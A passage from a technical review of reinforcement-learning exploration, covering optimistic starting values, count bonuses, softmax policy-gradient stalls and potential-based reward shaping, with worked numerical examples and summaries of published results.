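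Q ← (1 − η)Q + ηb

They designed this rule to make agents forget outdated estimates when an environment changes, but a high baseline also makes unvisited states attractive. On RiverSwim they set η to 0.25 and the baseline b to 5,000, five times what an agent earns in an episode by swimming left. In a simple table of estimates, ten updates would move an unvisited state's value 94% of the way to the baseline.

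The optimistic version improved learning on RiverSwim over ten runs. On DeepSea, it reliably solved grids of up to 50 rows and occasionally solved grids of up to 70. A random agent would need about 10¹⁵ episodes to solve a 50-row grid. However, the program must generate valid states, which is difficult when states are camera images. The designer also has to choose the baseline and phase out the optimism so that the agent can settle on a good policy.

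A count bonus pays the agent for actions it has rarely tried. In the simplest case, BRIEE adds a bonus of this form to the task's own reward, up to a fixed maximum:

b = β/√(λ + N)

Here N is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, β sets the size of the bonus, and λ keeps the bonus finite when N is zero. Suppose λ is 1, β is 100, and a RiverSwim agent has swum left 200 times from the first position without ever trying right. Swimming left earns 5 plus a bonus of about 7, while swimming right earns a bonus of 100, so the agent tries right. If β were 1, no bonus could exceed 1 and the agent would keep swimming left to collect the 5. The bonus therefore has to be large enough to outweigh the misleading reward, whose size the designer may not know.

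Counting also requires the agent to recognise when it has returned to a state, which is hard with noisy observations. BRIEE learns to group observations by their underlying state and counts visits to the groups. HOMER learns a similar grouping by training a classifier to distinguish real transitions from scrambled ones, then trains a policy to reach each group. For both algorithms, the number of episodes needed provably grows polynomially with the number of steps, not exponentially. But the proven bounds are enormous. BRIEE's includes the number of steps to the ninth power and the number of actions to the fourteenth, and for 100 steps and ten actions, these two factors alone multiply to 10³². In practice, both algorithms solved locks of that size, and BRIEE needed fewer episodes than HOMER.

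In the third approach, posterior sampling, the agent maintains a range of plausible beliefs about the environment, draws one at the start of each episode, and acts as if it were true until the episode ends. If one draw in a hundred favours swimming right everywhere, the RiverSwim agent will head right for a whole episode about once in a hundred episodes, and such an episode nearly always reaches the last position. The epsilon-greedy agent that prefers left needs more than two million episodes to get there.

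Exact posterior sampling is rarely practical with neural networks, so researchers approximate it by training several networks and following one of them for each episode. Störck and colleagues' method did better than a version of this approach on DeepSea grids of 30 rows or more.

### When simple exploration is enough

Epsilon-greedy exploration remains popular despite these failures, partly because it is easy to implement. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) note in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* that the known methods with strong guarantees for general function approximation must either solve difficult optimisation problems or sample from complicated distributions. An epsilon-greedy agent only has to fit its estimates to its data.

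To describe when that is sufficient, Dann and colleagues define the myopic exploration gap. Suppose the agent currently prefers policy π and explores around it. For tasks with a finite number of states and actions, the gap is:

α = the largest value of [V(π′) − V(π)]/√c

V is a policy's expected total reward, π′ can be any other policy, and c is at least 1. At every step, the exploring agent must reach each state-action pair at least 1/c times as often as π′ and π each do. A large gap means that some policy, not necessarily the best one, is clearly better and that the agent often tries what that policy would do.

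Dann and colleagues proved that the number of episodes an agent spends on policies with a gap of at least α grows no faster than 1/α², times factors for episode length and problem complexity. They also proved a nearly matching lower bound for epsilon-greedy exploration.

An agent faces a 30-step lock with ten actions and, for simplicity, one good state per step. It explores with ε = 0.1 and currently prefers a wrong action at every step. If the reward comes only from a complete solution, no other policy improves on the current one. The exploring agent takes each correct action with probability 0.01, so c is 100³⁰ and 1/α² is 10⁶⁰. If each correct step instead earns 1/30, correcting just the first action is an improvement. The agent makes that one change and otherwise follows its preferred policy about once in 1,500 episodes, so 1/α² is at most 1,500 × 30², or about 1.4 million.

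A small reward for mistakes hardly changes the 10⁶⁰, but it makes the agent more likely to adopt the all-wrong policy in the first place.

Simple exploration is therefore enough when random deviations reach every important state reasonably often, as on the frozen lake, or when the rewards ensure that every poor policy has a better one only a few changes away. Otherwise, the guarantee is weak. For an epsilon-greedy agent, Dann and colleagues could only prove that the gap is at least (ε/A)^(H/2) times the policy's shortfall from the best one, a bound that shrinks exponentially as the episode gets longer.

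The theory assumes that ε stays fixed and that the agent fits its estimates exactly. It is also hard to use as a warning before training, because the gap depends on the environment's transitions and on what better policies would earn, which designers usually don't know for a new task.

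## How policy-gradient learning settles on a poor policy

The epsilon-greedy agent on the river failed because it almost never reached the larger reward. A policy-gradient learner can stall even when given the exact reward for every action, because it adjusts the probabilities of common actions faster than those of rare ones. A fairly good action that the policy already chooses often can therefore gain probability faster than a better one. An agent that learns from its own experience also gets no information about states it doesn't visit.

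### The softmax gradient

Suppose an agent makes a single choice among several actions. Its policy stores a number θ(a), called a preference, for each action a, and the softmax function turns the preferences into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ_b exp(θ(b))

The expected reward is r̄ = Σ_b π(b) r(b). Raising θ(a) by a small amount δ raises π(a) by δπ(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers the probability of every other action b by δπ(a)π(b). Adding up the effects on the expected reward gives the gradient:

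∂r̄/∂θ(a) = π(a) r(a) − π(a) Σ_b π(b) r(b) = π(a) [r(a) − r̄]

The learner changes each preference by this amount times a learning rate. The term in brackets is the action's advantage. In practice, learners estimate the advantage from samples. GRPO's samples are a group of answers to the same prompt.

Take three actions with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0. With the probabilities below, the average reward is 0.45.

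| Action | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.05 | 0.55 | +0.0275 |
| Second-best | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.35 | +0.175 |
| Worst | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −0.2025 |

The best action has the largest advantage, but the second-best action is ten times as likely, so its preference rises more than six times as much. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.4, the second-best action's probability passes 90% after about 30 updates. The best action's probability falls to about 2.3% before it recovers, and it takes roughly 650 updates to reach 50%. If the second-best action's reward were 0 instead of 0.8, the best action would reach 50% in about 40 updates. The reward of 0.8 is therefore deceptive for this learner from this starting point.

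Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, explain why the wrong action keeps gaining probability. Once the policy chooses the second-best action nearly every time, the average reward is close to that action's reward of 0.8. Occasional choices of the worst action can keep the average slightly below 0.8, which gives the second-best action a positive advantage. Because its probability is close to 1, its preference grows by nearly all of that advantage, while the best action's preference grows by only a small fraction of its own advantage.

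Near this policy, the best action gains faster than the second-best only if π(best)/π(worst) is at least (0.8 − 0)/(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 2. If the second-best action's reward were 0.99 instead of 0.8, the ratio would have to be at least about 50. A second-best reward closer to the best thus makes the policy harder to leave, although the learner also loses less reward by staying there.

### Convergence that takes millions of updates

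This learner is not at a local optimum, because small changes to its preferences can always raise its expected reward. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that with exact gradients it eventually reaches the best policy. After t updates, its expected reward falls short of the best policy's by at most a constant divided by c²t, where c is the lowest probability it gives the best action during training. If c is 0.001, dividing by c² multiplies this bound by a million.

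Simulations show how much the starting policy matters. With three actions that had rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, a policy that started with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 was close to the best one after 100 updates. With the first two probabilities swapped, the learner needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best action. In an example with five actions, it spent about eight million updates near a policy that nearly always chose a suboptimal action. The learner used exact gradients, so unlucky samples did not cause these delays.

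Mei, Xiao and colleagues proved in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* that for some starting policies, the escape time is at least inversely proportional to the best action's initial probability. If that probability is ten times smaller, escape can therefore take ten times as long. The proof covers any learning rate up to 1, and the paper reports that larger learning rates and normalised gradients did not work well either.

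For a single choice, starting with equal probabilities prevents the worst delays, because with K actions the best action's probability then never falls below 1/K. In the three-action example, the best action would start at 33% instead of 5%. A designer can easily start a new policy this way, but a policy that has learned from demonstrations or an earlier task may start by strongly favouring the wrong action.

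### Delays that compound along a chain

Equal starting probabilities are not enough when choices depend on one another. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed tasks in which the learner needs at least this many updates to bring its average shortfall down to 0.07:

(c₁/η) × |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

Here |S| is the number of states, η is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The exponent grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards matter.

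The assumptions are mostly favourable to the learner. It has exact gradients, starts with equal action probabilities and is equally likely to begin in any state. No state has more than three actions, and all rewards lie between −1 and 1. The theorem also requires γ to be above 0.96, η to be below (1 − γ)²/5, and the number of states to be at least of order 1/(1 − γ)⁶.

The main states form a chain. At the far end, one action gives a reward of about 1 and the other about −1, so a policy that chooses at random averages about 0 there. In the earlier states, the agent can stop and take about 0.5 or continue for no immediate reward. Continuing would be worth nearly 1 if the agent acted well in the later states, but it is worth less than 0.5 until the agent has learned to do so. Policy-gradient updates therefore first make the agent more likely to stop.

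While the agent is still learning how to act in later states, its probability of continuing from an earlier state keeps falling. By the time continuing becomes worthwhile, the agent almost never does it, so its preference for continuing recovers very slowly. Li and colleagues proved that if a state takes T updates to learn, the state two places before it takes at least on the order of T^1.5. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places before it take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

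This result is about specially built tasks, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice. It also applies only to a small, constant learning rate. Li and colleagues suggest that adaptive learning rates might help.

### States the agent no longer visits

In a task with several states, the softmax gradient has one more factor. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives it as:

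∂V/∂θ(s, a) = d(s) π(a|s) A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

V is the expected discounted reward, A(s, a) is the advantage of action a in state s, and d(s) is the share of its time the agent spends in s, with later steps counting for less. If the agent never visits s, d(s) is zero, so the preferences there don't change, however good or bad they are.

Li and colleagues ruled this problem out by letting the agent start in any state, but most agents always start in the same place. On a long combination lock, where a single mistake ends all progress, an untrained agent almost never reaches the later steps and so gets no gradient from them. The guarantee of eventual success also fails when the training starts leave out a state, and Mei and colleagues gave an example in which the learner then converges to a suboptimal policy.

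A bonus for unfamiliar observations can draw the agent to new states, but the agent may later forget how to reach them. Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020) tested this in *PC-PG* on a lock with two sides. The agent's first action determines which side it enters. Each correct step carries a penalty of 1/H, where H is the length of the lock, and a mistake ends the agent's progress without a penalty. The reward for completing a side is 5 on one and 2 on the other, so the two sides are worth about 4 and 1 after the step penalties. An immediate mistake is worth 0.

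The agent can't tell which side is better until it has completed both. PPO with an exploration bonus tended to complete one side and forget the other. Suppose the agent has explored the first few steps on both sides and then follows the bonus to the end of the side that gives a reward of 2. The early steps on the other side are now familiar, so they no longer earn much of a bonus, and further training has changed the policy that got the agent through them. The unexplored steps beyond them would still earn a bonus, but the agent no longer reaches them.

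PC-PG prevents this by keeping its earlier policies in a "policy cover", so called because together they cover the states the agent has learned to reach. The algorithm uses the cover to choose where it trains the new policy, and rewards the new policy for reaching states that the cover rarely visits. If one of ten equally likely past policies reaches a certain part of the lock, sampling from the cover still leads there a tenth as often as that policy did, even if the newest policy never goes there. The d(s) term in the gradient then depends on the whole cover and does not vanish when the current policy changes.

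Agarwal and colleagues proved that, in tasks small enough to list every state, the number of samples PC-PG needs grows only polynomially with the horizon and the numbers of states and actions. They proved a similar result for some larger tasks with a linear structure. The algorithm has to store and rerun old policies, and the analysis assumes that the agent can return to the start whenever it needs to.

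Occasional visits may still not be enough if the agent's neural network has limited capacity. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an agent that chooses between two branches, S and E, and then has to reproduce two of three input values. Its network has only two dimensions for storing the three values, so some of them must overlap.

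Values 1 and 2 never occur together on branch S, so an agent that always chooses S can store them in the same direction without making errors. On branch E, they occur together half the time, and the agent confuses them. In one example, S earns 0, and E would earn 0.5 with a network trained for E. But with the network trained for S, E earns −0.5, so trying E seems to confirm that S is better.

In this model, an agent that initially chooses E less than about 38% of the time eventually always chooses S, even though it is given the exact returns and its network fits its own data as well as possible. The trap can persist even when the agent must keep choosing E with a small probability, because errors on E are then too rare to have much effect on the network's training. To avoid the trap, the agent needs enough training data from E. Shi and colleagues proved that replaying old data can prevent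 the trap if the best action keeps enough weight. In their experiments with PPO, agents with networks of the same size learned opposite rankings of the returns when they started out favouring different actions, and training on neglected states improved performance.

### What the remedies change

Several remedies change the gradient or the reward instead of the states the agent visits. The table shows how each affects the first update in the three-action example, before the update is multiplied by the learning rate.

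| Method | Change for the best action | Change for the second-best |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | +0.0275 | +0.175 |
| Entropy bonus, τ = 0.2 | +0.049 | +0.159 |
| Natural gradient | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Reward noise, on average | +0.0275 | +0.175 |
| Dropping below-average actions | +0.017 | +0.074 |

An entropy bonus adds −τ log π(a) to each action's reward, where τ sets its strength. The second-best action still gains more probability at first, but the best action's bonus grows as that action becomes rarer. With τ = 0.2, the bonus is about 0.75 when the best action's probability is 2.3%, which widens its lead in reward from 0.2 to about 0.95. In the five-action simulation by Mei and colleagues, a bonus of this strength made learning much faster.

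The bonus also changes which policy is optimal. In the three-action example, the learner would end up choosing the best action only 73% of the time and the second-best 27%. Mei and colleagues suggest removing the bonus once the best action is the most likely, although a designer may not know when that happens. They also point out that the bonus doesn't depend on what the agent still has to learn about its environment. It makes the agent act more randomly in the states it reaches, which helps little on a long lock.

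For a single choice, the natural gradient removes the factor π(a) and changes each action's preference in proportion to its advantage. The best action's preference rises fastest from the first update, so that action overtakes the second-best after 29 updates at a learning rate of 0.4. In longer tasks, the number of updates needed doesn't depend on the number of states and grows only polynomially with 1/(1 − γ), so the delays in Li and colleagues' chain don't compound in the same way.

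These results assume exact advantages. In a real run, the agent must estimate the best action's advantage from the one attempt in twenty that uses it, and it can't estimate advantages in states it never reaches. Agarwal and colleagues list natural gradients among the methods that can need exponentially many samples because they don't seek out new states. PPO, which Li and colleagues describe as building on natural gradients, still failed on the combination locks.

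Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, add zero-mean noise to the rewards and reduce it during training. The average update stays the same, but individual updates vary more. If the noise on each of the three rewards has a standard deviation of 0.5, the best action's preference gains more than the second-best's in about one in five updates. A run of such updates could free the learner, but bad luck could also trap it more deeply.

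Ma and colleagues prove that noise makes behaviour more varied, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent finds something better. In their experiments on simulated robots, noise improved PPO and another standard algorithm with both sparse and dense rewards, and helped agents escape local optima in several tasks.

Mei and Osband's method reduces the influence of rare actions with below-average rewards, and its limiting version ignores all below-average actions. The second-best action still gains more than the best action from the first update. But when the best action's probability has fallen to 2.3%, the limiting version raises the best action's preference and lowers the second-best's, because the worst action no longer contributes to the update. Mei and Osband proved that near such a policy, this version's escape time grows only logarithmically with the ratio of the wrong action's probability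 to the best action's.

That proof assumes separate preferences for every state. In a neural network, states share parameters, so an update that improves the policy in one state can worsen it in another. Mei and Osband constructed an example in which their method stops at a suboptimal policy for this reason. But when they used the method to train a network to classify handwritten digits, the network recovered from bad starting points faster than it did with the ordinary gradient.

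## Shaping potentials that keep the optimal policy but slow learning

Robo-Dopamine's correction for stalling robots is an example of potential-based shaping, which adds rewards without changing the best policy. At each step, the agent receives the discounted change in the potential Φ of its state:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the action and s′ is the state after it. The potential Φ can be any function of the state, such as minus the distance to the goal. A badly chosen potential can still make the best policy much harder to find.

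### Why the added rewards cancel

Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up as follows:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

In the discounted sum of the shaping rewards, the potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. After T steps, the total is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In an endless episode with bounded potentials, the first term shrinks to zero. If the episode ends, the designer has to set the final state's potential to zero. Otherwise, as Forbes and colleagues explain, the agent could change its total by choosing where to finish. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This amount is the same for every policy that starts in the same state, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

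This is why the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell holds. They also proved that, without knowledge of how the environment works, no other form of added reward is guaranteed to keep the optimal policy.

This does little to help a learner heading for a trap, as the line of six positions shows. In this version, the potentials are the old dense scores, γ is 0.9, and the learner gets a reward of 10 for reaching position 6, where the episode ends and the potential is zero.

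| Move | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping reward | 0.9 | 0.8 | −1.1 | −1.0 | 0 |

After discounting, these rewards add up to zero, so the full route is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6, the same as without shaping. An agent that stops at position 3 loses 0.2 per step, which eventually cancels what it earned getting there, so stopping is worth zero. The best policy is still to walk to position 6. But an agent that has never reached it has only experienced two rewarded moves followed by two penalised ones.

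### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, worked out what shaping does to Q-learning. After each action, Q-learning moves its estimate Q(s, a) a fraction of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that doesn't but starts with Φ(s) added to every estimate. Their errors on the same step are:

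- With shaping: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)
- With the potential as a starting value: r + γ max[Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

The two expressions are equal, so if both learners have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amounts and always differ by Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, it doesn't affect which action has the highest estimate. Epsilon-greedy and softmax learners choose actions with the same probabilities in both cases. When the estimates are stored in a table, Wiewiora recommended setting the starting values instead of using shaping rewards.

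The equivalence no longer holds if the potential changes during training, although the best policy stays the same. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this invariance to keep improving a potential that a vision-language model supplies. How fast a potential can change without disrupting learning is an open problem even for agents that use a simple table, according to the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

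### Overrated dead ends and underrated routes

A potential gives all actions in a state the same starting value, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice among them until the agent has tried one. If that action leads to a state whose potential is too high, the action's estimated value rises above those of the untried actions and the agent repeats it, whereas if the potential is too low, the estimate falls and the agent mostly avoids the action. At the U-shaped wall, a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal is too high in the pocket and too low along the route around the wall.

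The agent takes far longer to correct an underrated action than an overrated one. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the values of the next states are already correct, each update removes a tenth of the error, so an error of 5 falls below 0.1 after 38 updates. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes its preferred action on 92.5% of visits, so it corrects an overrated preferred action in about 41 visits. It takes each of the other actions on only one visit in 40, so correcting an underrated one by the same amount takes about 1,500 visits.

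The agent may switch to the underrated action before its value is fully corrected. If that action is really worth 1 more than the preferred one, its estimate becomes the higher of the two once its error falls below 1, after 16 updates or about 640 visits. But the calculation assumes that the next states' values are correct, which they seldom are early in training. An overrated dead end with many states takes longer to correct because each state's estimate is updated from others that are also too high. On an underrated route, the agent reaches the second step only when it happens to take the first, so it corrects the later steps even more slowly.

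Wiewiora cites earlier supporting theory, which shows that the time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting values are too low, but only polynomially if they are too high and the environment has no randomness. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) also reports earlier work on epsilon-greedy agents, whose efficiency depended on how optimistic the starting values were relative to the potential. It is therefore safer to overestimate every value than to underestimate, as with the optimistic starting values on the river.

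### Shifting the potential by a constant

The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, show that with this potential, the best action in every state has an expected reward of exactly zero, and every other action has a negative one. The agent can then recognise a mistake immediately. Computing this potential amounts to solving the task, so Zou and colleagues estimate it from related tasks.

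Even with the ideal potential, an agent can learn slowly if its initial value estimates are poorly chosen. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with Q-learning on a 25-by-25 grid. When all estimates started at 1, every action looked worse after the agent had tried it, so the agent had to keep trying the others. When they started at −1, many wrong actions looked better after one attempt, and the agent settled on whichever it had tried early. It did not converge within 100,000 steps from either starting value. It learned quickly when the estimates started at zero, and did better still when they started very close to zero. The paper gives that last value as 0.01, but only −0.01 is consistent with its argument.

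The size of the shaping reward matters because of the agent's first update. If every estimate starts at Q₀, an action's estimate rises only if its total reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. Suppose the task also gives a constant reward r at every step. Moving to a state with a higher potential then looks attractive only if:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q₀

Müller and Kudenko remove r and Q₀ from this condition by subtracting b/(1 − γ) from the potential of every state except those that end the episode. This adds b to the reward for every step that doesn't end the episode. Setting b to (1 − γ)Q₀ − r simplifies the condition to γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > 0 without changing the agent's starting estimates. This is useful for neural networks, whose starting estimates are hard to control.

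In another gridworld test, Müller and Kudenko used a potential that increased towards the goal, with no walls in the way and a reward only at the goal. They tried three starting values, each with several constant shifts of the potential. For each starting value, the agent learned the best policy within 250,000 steps only with the shift given by the formula. A potential that ranks every state correctly can therefore be almost useless if it is off by a constant.

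The shift creates a new problem at the end of episodes. With a reward of −1 per step, estimates starting at zero and γ = 0.95, b is 1 and the shift lowers the potential by 20. The final state keeps its potential of zero, so the last step of an episode earns about 20 extra reward. Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero when an episode ran out of time, so some agents learned to return to where time had run out instead of looking for the goal. With the right shift, runs either converged very quickly or not at all.

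A potential that rises smoothly can also penalize correct steps. If the potential is positive, a step that raises it by δ earns a negative shaping reward when δ is less than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ. Suppose the potential rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the 48 steps across a 25-by-25 grid, and γ is 0.95. Each correct step then raises the potential by about 0.021, and once the potential exceeds about 0.4, every correct step short of the goal earns a negative shaping reward. Müller and Kudenko write that positive potentials cause this problem mainly at the start of the route, but their inequality implies that it occurs near the end. With negative potentials, small steps backwards can earn a positive shaping reward.

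One solution is to make the potential grow exponentially. With a base of 32, each of the 48 steps multiplies the potential by about 1.075, which is more than 1/γ (about 1.053), so every correct step earns a positive reward. The designer has to choose a base large enough to give a positive reward for the smallest step that should count as progress.

Müller and Kudenko also tested the shift with DQN on two standard control tasks, with ten training runs per setting. In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole and receives a reward of 1 per step. In Mountain Car, the agent has to rock a weak car back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out, and it receives a reward of -1 per step.

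| Task | Potential | Shifts that worked | Shifts that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Higher when the pole is upright | b of 0 or less | b above 0 |
| Mountain Car | Higher at greater speed | b = 0 and, best of all, b = 1 | All others tested |

The results fit the formula, which gives a recommended b of about −1 for Cart Pole and 1 for Mountain Car. In Cart Pole, the exact value hardly mattered as long as b wasn't positive.

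But a shift doesn't solve every problem. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried one on the walled grid where 3 of 10 agents with the walking-distance potential had never learned the task. Their potential was negative, so an agent far from the goal earned a small bonus at every step, even for standing still. In the failed runs, an episode that ran out of time had a higher undiscounted total reward than one that reached the goal. Raising the potential by 1 turned the bonus for waiting into a penalty, but 2 of 10 agents still never learned the task, so something other than the constant must have contributed to the failures.

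### More noise for policy gradients

The equivalence with starting values applies to learners that estimate the value of actions. For policy-gradient learning, *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proved that potential-based shaping leaves the expected update unchanged and can increase its variance. From any step onwards, the shaping rewards add up to minus the current state's potential whichever action the agent takes next, so on average they can't favour any action.

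A single choice between two actions that earn 1 and 0 illustrates the effect on the variance. If the agent chooses each action half the time, its sampled update to the better action's preference is half the total reward when it picks that action and negative half the total reward when it picks the other. The starting state's potential reduces both totals by the same amount.

| Starting potential | Update after the better action | Update after the worse action | Average | Standard deviation |
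|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | −4.5 | 5 | 0.25 | 4.75 |

With a potential of 0.5, shaping removes the noise. With a potential of 10, choosing the better action lowers the agent's preference for it, and the update is in the correct direction only when averaged over many samples. Estimating the update equally well at this potential would take 361 times as many samples as without shaping.

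This seems to conflict with the gains that Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured when they used a walking-distance potential with PPO. But PPO also trains a second network, called a critic, to predict future reward, and it evaluates actions using those predictions, not just complete totals. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that shaping would have no effect on these evaluations if the critic's predictions already accounted for the potential. An untrained critic's predictions don't, so the potential can influence early updates for better or worse.

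### Experiments with misleading potentials

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also found a clear case of harm. On the walled grid with the smaller field of view, the success rate averaged over training was 0.94 with the sparse reward and 0.82 with the straight-line potential, a statistically significant difference in a preplanned test. By the end of training, the rates were 0.96 and 0.93, so the potential mainly delayed learning.

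On the lava grid, the potentials led to more deaths early in training. Lava ends the episode, so its potential has to be zero, while the potentials of all other states are negative. Stepping into lava therefore earns a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gives about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Dying is still never the best policy, because the agent gives up the reward for reaching the goal. This table shows the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps:

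| Field of view | Sparse reward | Walking-distance potential | Straight-line potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 22.5% | 28.9% | 53.3% |
| Smaller | 18.7% | 43.0% | 58.2% |

The walking-distance potential still sped up learning on this grid overall. The extra deaths mattered little in simulation but would be unacceptable with a real robot.

The formula is still better than an ordinary progress bonus. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar rewarded each reduction in straight-line distance without penalising increases, none of 20 agents learned either task. The agents collected the bonus by moving in loops.

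In *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues deliberately included a flawed potential in Mountain Car. It rises as the car moves right, towards the goal, but the car first has to move left to gain speed. A second potential rises with the car's height. The table gives the average number of steps per test episode, over 1,000 training runs of 100 episodes each.

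| Potential | First fifth of training | Last fifth of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 785 | 185 |
| Position | 379 | 290 |
| Height | 594 | 182 |
| Vote of position and height | 331 | 180 |

The position potential halved the number of steps at first, but by the end the agent took over 100 more steps than one without shaping. A designer who stopped the comparison early would have chosen the wrong potential. All the learners used data from a car that acted at random, so the potential could not have affected exploration and must have harmed performance only through the learners' estimates.

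In *RECREG* (2026), a study of agents that must obey safety rules, an automatically generated potential made one learning method settle on a suboptimal policy and led another to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward. A different shaping method, based on repeated cycles of behaviour, improved both learners.

### Learning with several potentials at once

The last row of the Mountain Car table shows one defence. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a separate set of estimates for each potential, all from the same experience. Each set ranks the car's three actions, giving two points to the first, one to the second and none to the last, and the car takes the action with the most points in total. Using ranks prevents a potential with large values from dominating the others. The combined policy roughly matched the position potential early on and the height potential later.

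A third potential, based on speed, was the best on its own, taking 182 steps at the start of training and 150 at the end. The vote of all three took 215 and 162. Voting therefore took slightly more steps than the best potential, but the designer didn't have to know which one that was.

In a follow-up, *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles*, Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2015) also addressed the size of the potential. A potential that is too small makes no difference, and one that is too large can outweigh the task's own reward for a long time. They multiplied each of the three potentials by five factors, from 1 to 10,000, and had the resulting learners vote together with one that had no shaping. Performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of a vote among learners using three potentials with carefully tuned factors.

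The method is guaranteed to converge only if the agent collects data with a fixed or slowly changing policy, so the vote can't guide exploration. If that policy never takes an underrated route, none of the learners gets the data to correct its estimates. The vote can also fail if most of the potentials share the same error.

### Learned weights and fading advice

A program can learn how heavily to weight an added reward instead of choosing between potentials. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) trains the policy on r(s, a) + z(s, a)f(s, a), where r is the task's reward, f is the added reward and z is a learned weight for each state and action. An outer loop adjusts z so that the resulting policy earns more of r alone. It can lower z where the added reward misleads the agent and raise it where the reward helps.

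Gupta and colleagues' method, BARFI, also learns its own extra reward and favours rewards that let the agent learn quickly whether an action was good. They tested it with good and bad advice. The maximum score in their version of Cart Pole is 500, and the best scores in Mountain Car were about 1.

| Use of the advice | Cart Pole, good advice | Cart Pole, bad advice | Mountain Car, good advice | Mountain Car, partly good advice |
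|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the reward | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Used as a potential | 9 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| BARFI | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The Cart Pole results for the potential don't contradict the theorem, although they look backwards. The theorem covers only potentials that depend on the state, and the advice depended on the agent's action. The shaping rewards from any step onwards therefore add up to minus the advice for the current action, which penalises the actions the advice favours, whether they are good or bad. BARFI came close to the best score in every column, but its outer loop learns from the task's own reward, so it can't learn until the agent earns some.

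A designer can also fade out the advice. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) keeps the advice separate from Q, the agent's estimate of the task's reward. The agent chooses the action with the highest Q + ξΦ. Here Φ is a learned estimate of the value of following the advice, and ξ falls from 1 to 0 during training. Because the advice eventually has no influence, it can even depend on actions. In the paper's tests, agents found the best policy even with a bad adviser.

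But the speed of fading matters. Suppose the advice favours a wrong action by 5 points and the right action is really worth 1 more. Even with accurate estimates of the task's reward, the agent prefers the wrong action until ξ falls below 0.2. This takes 800 episodes if ξ falls evenly to zero over 1,000 episodes, and 80 if it does so over 100. The paper's experiments faded bad advice faster than good advice, but a designer often doesn't know in advance which kind it is. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises the fixed schedule for this reason and proposes a version that uses a bandit algorithm, which learns from results which option to choose.

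Fading removes the bias on schedule, whether or not the agent has tried the actions that the advice discouraged. If the agent has hardly tried them, its estimates of their value may still be wrong when ξ reaches zero, and it then has to find the right route with whatever exploration remains.

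## Partial-credit rewards in training language models

Programmers test code by running it on many inputs and checking the outputs. For a language model learning to program, the share of tests passed is a ready-made dense reward. If the tests are thorough, only a correct program gets the top score. But a program can pass most of the tests with an approach that small changes can't make correct. Training on partial credit can make a model more likely to choose that approach.

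### Scoring answers in groups

This kind of training needs tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programs or mathematics problems with known solutions. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a checker gives each one a reward r, and the training program turns the rewards into advantages:

A = (r − μ)/σ

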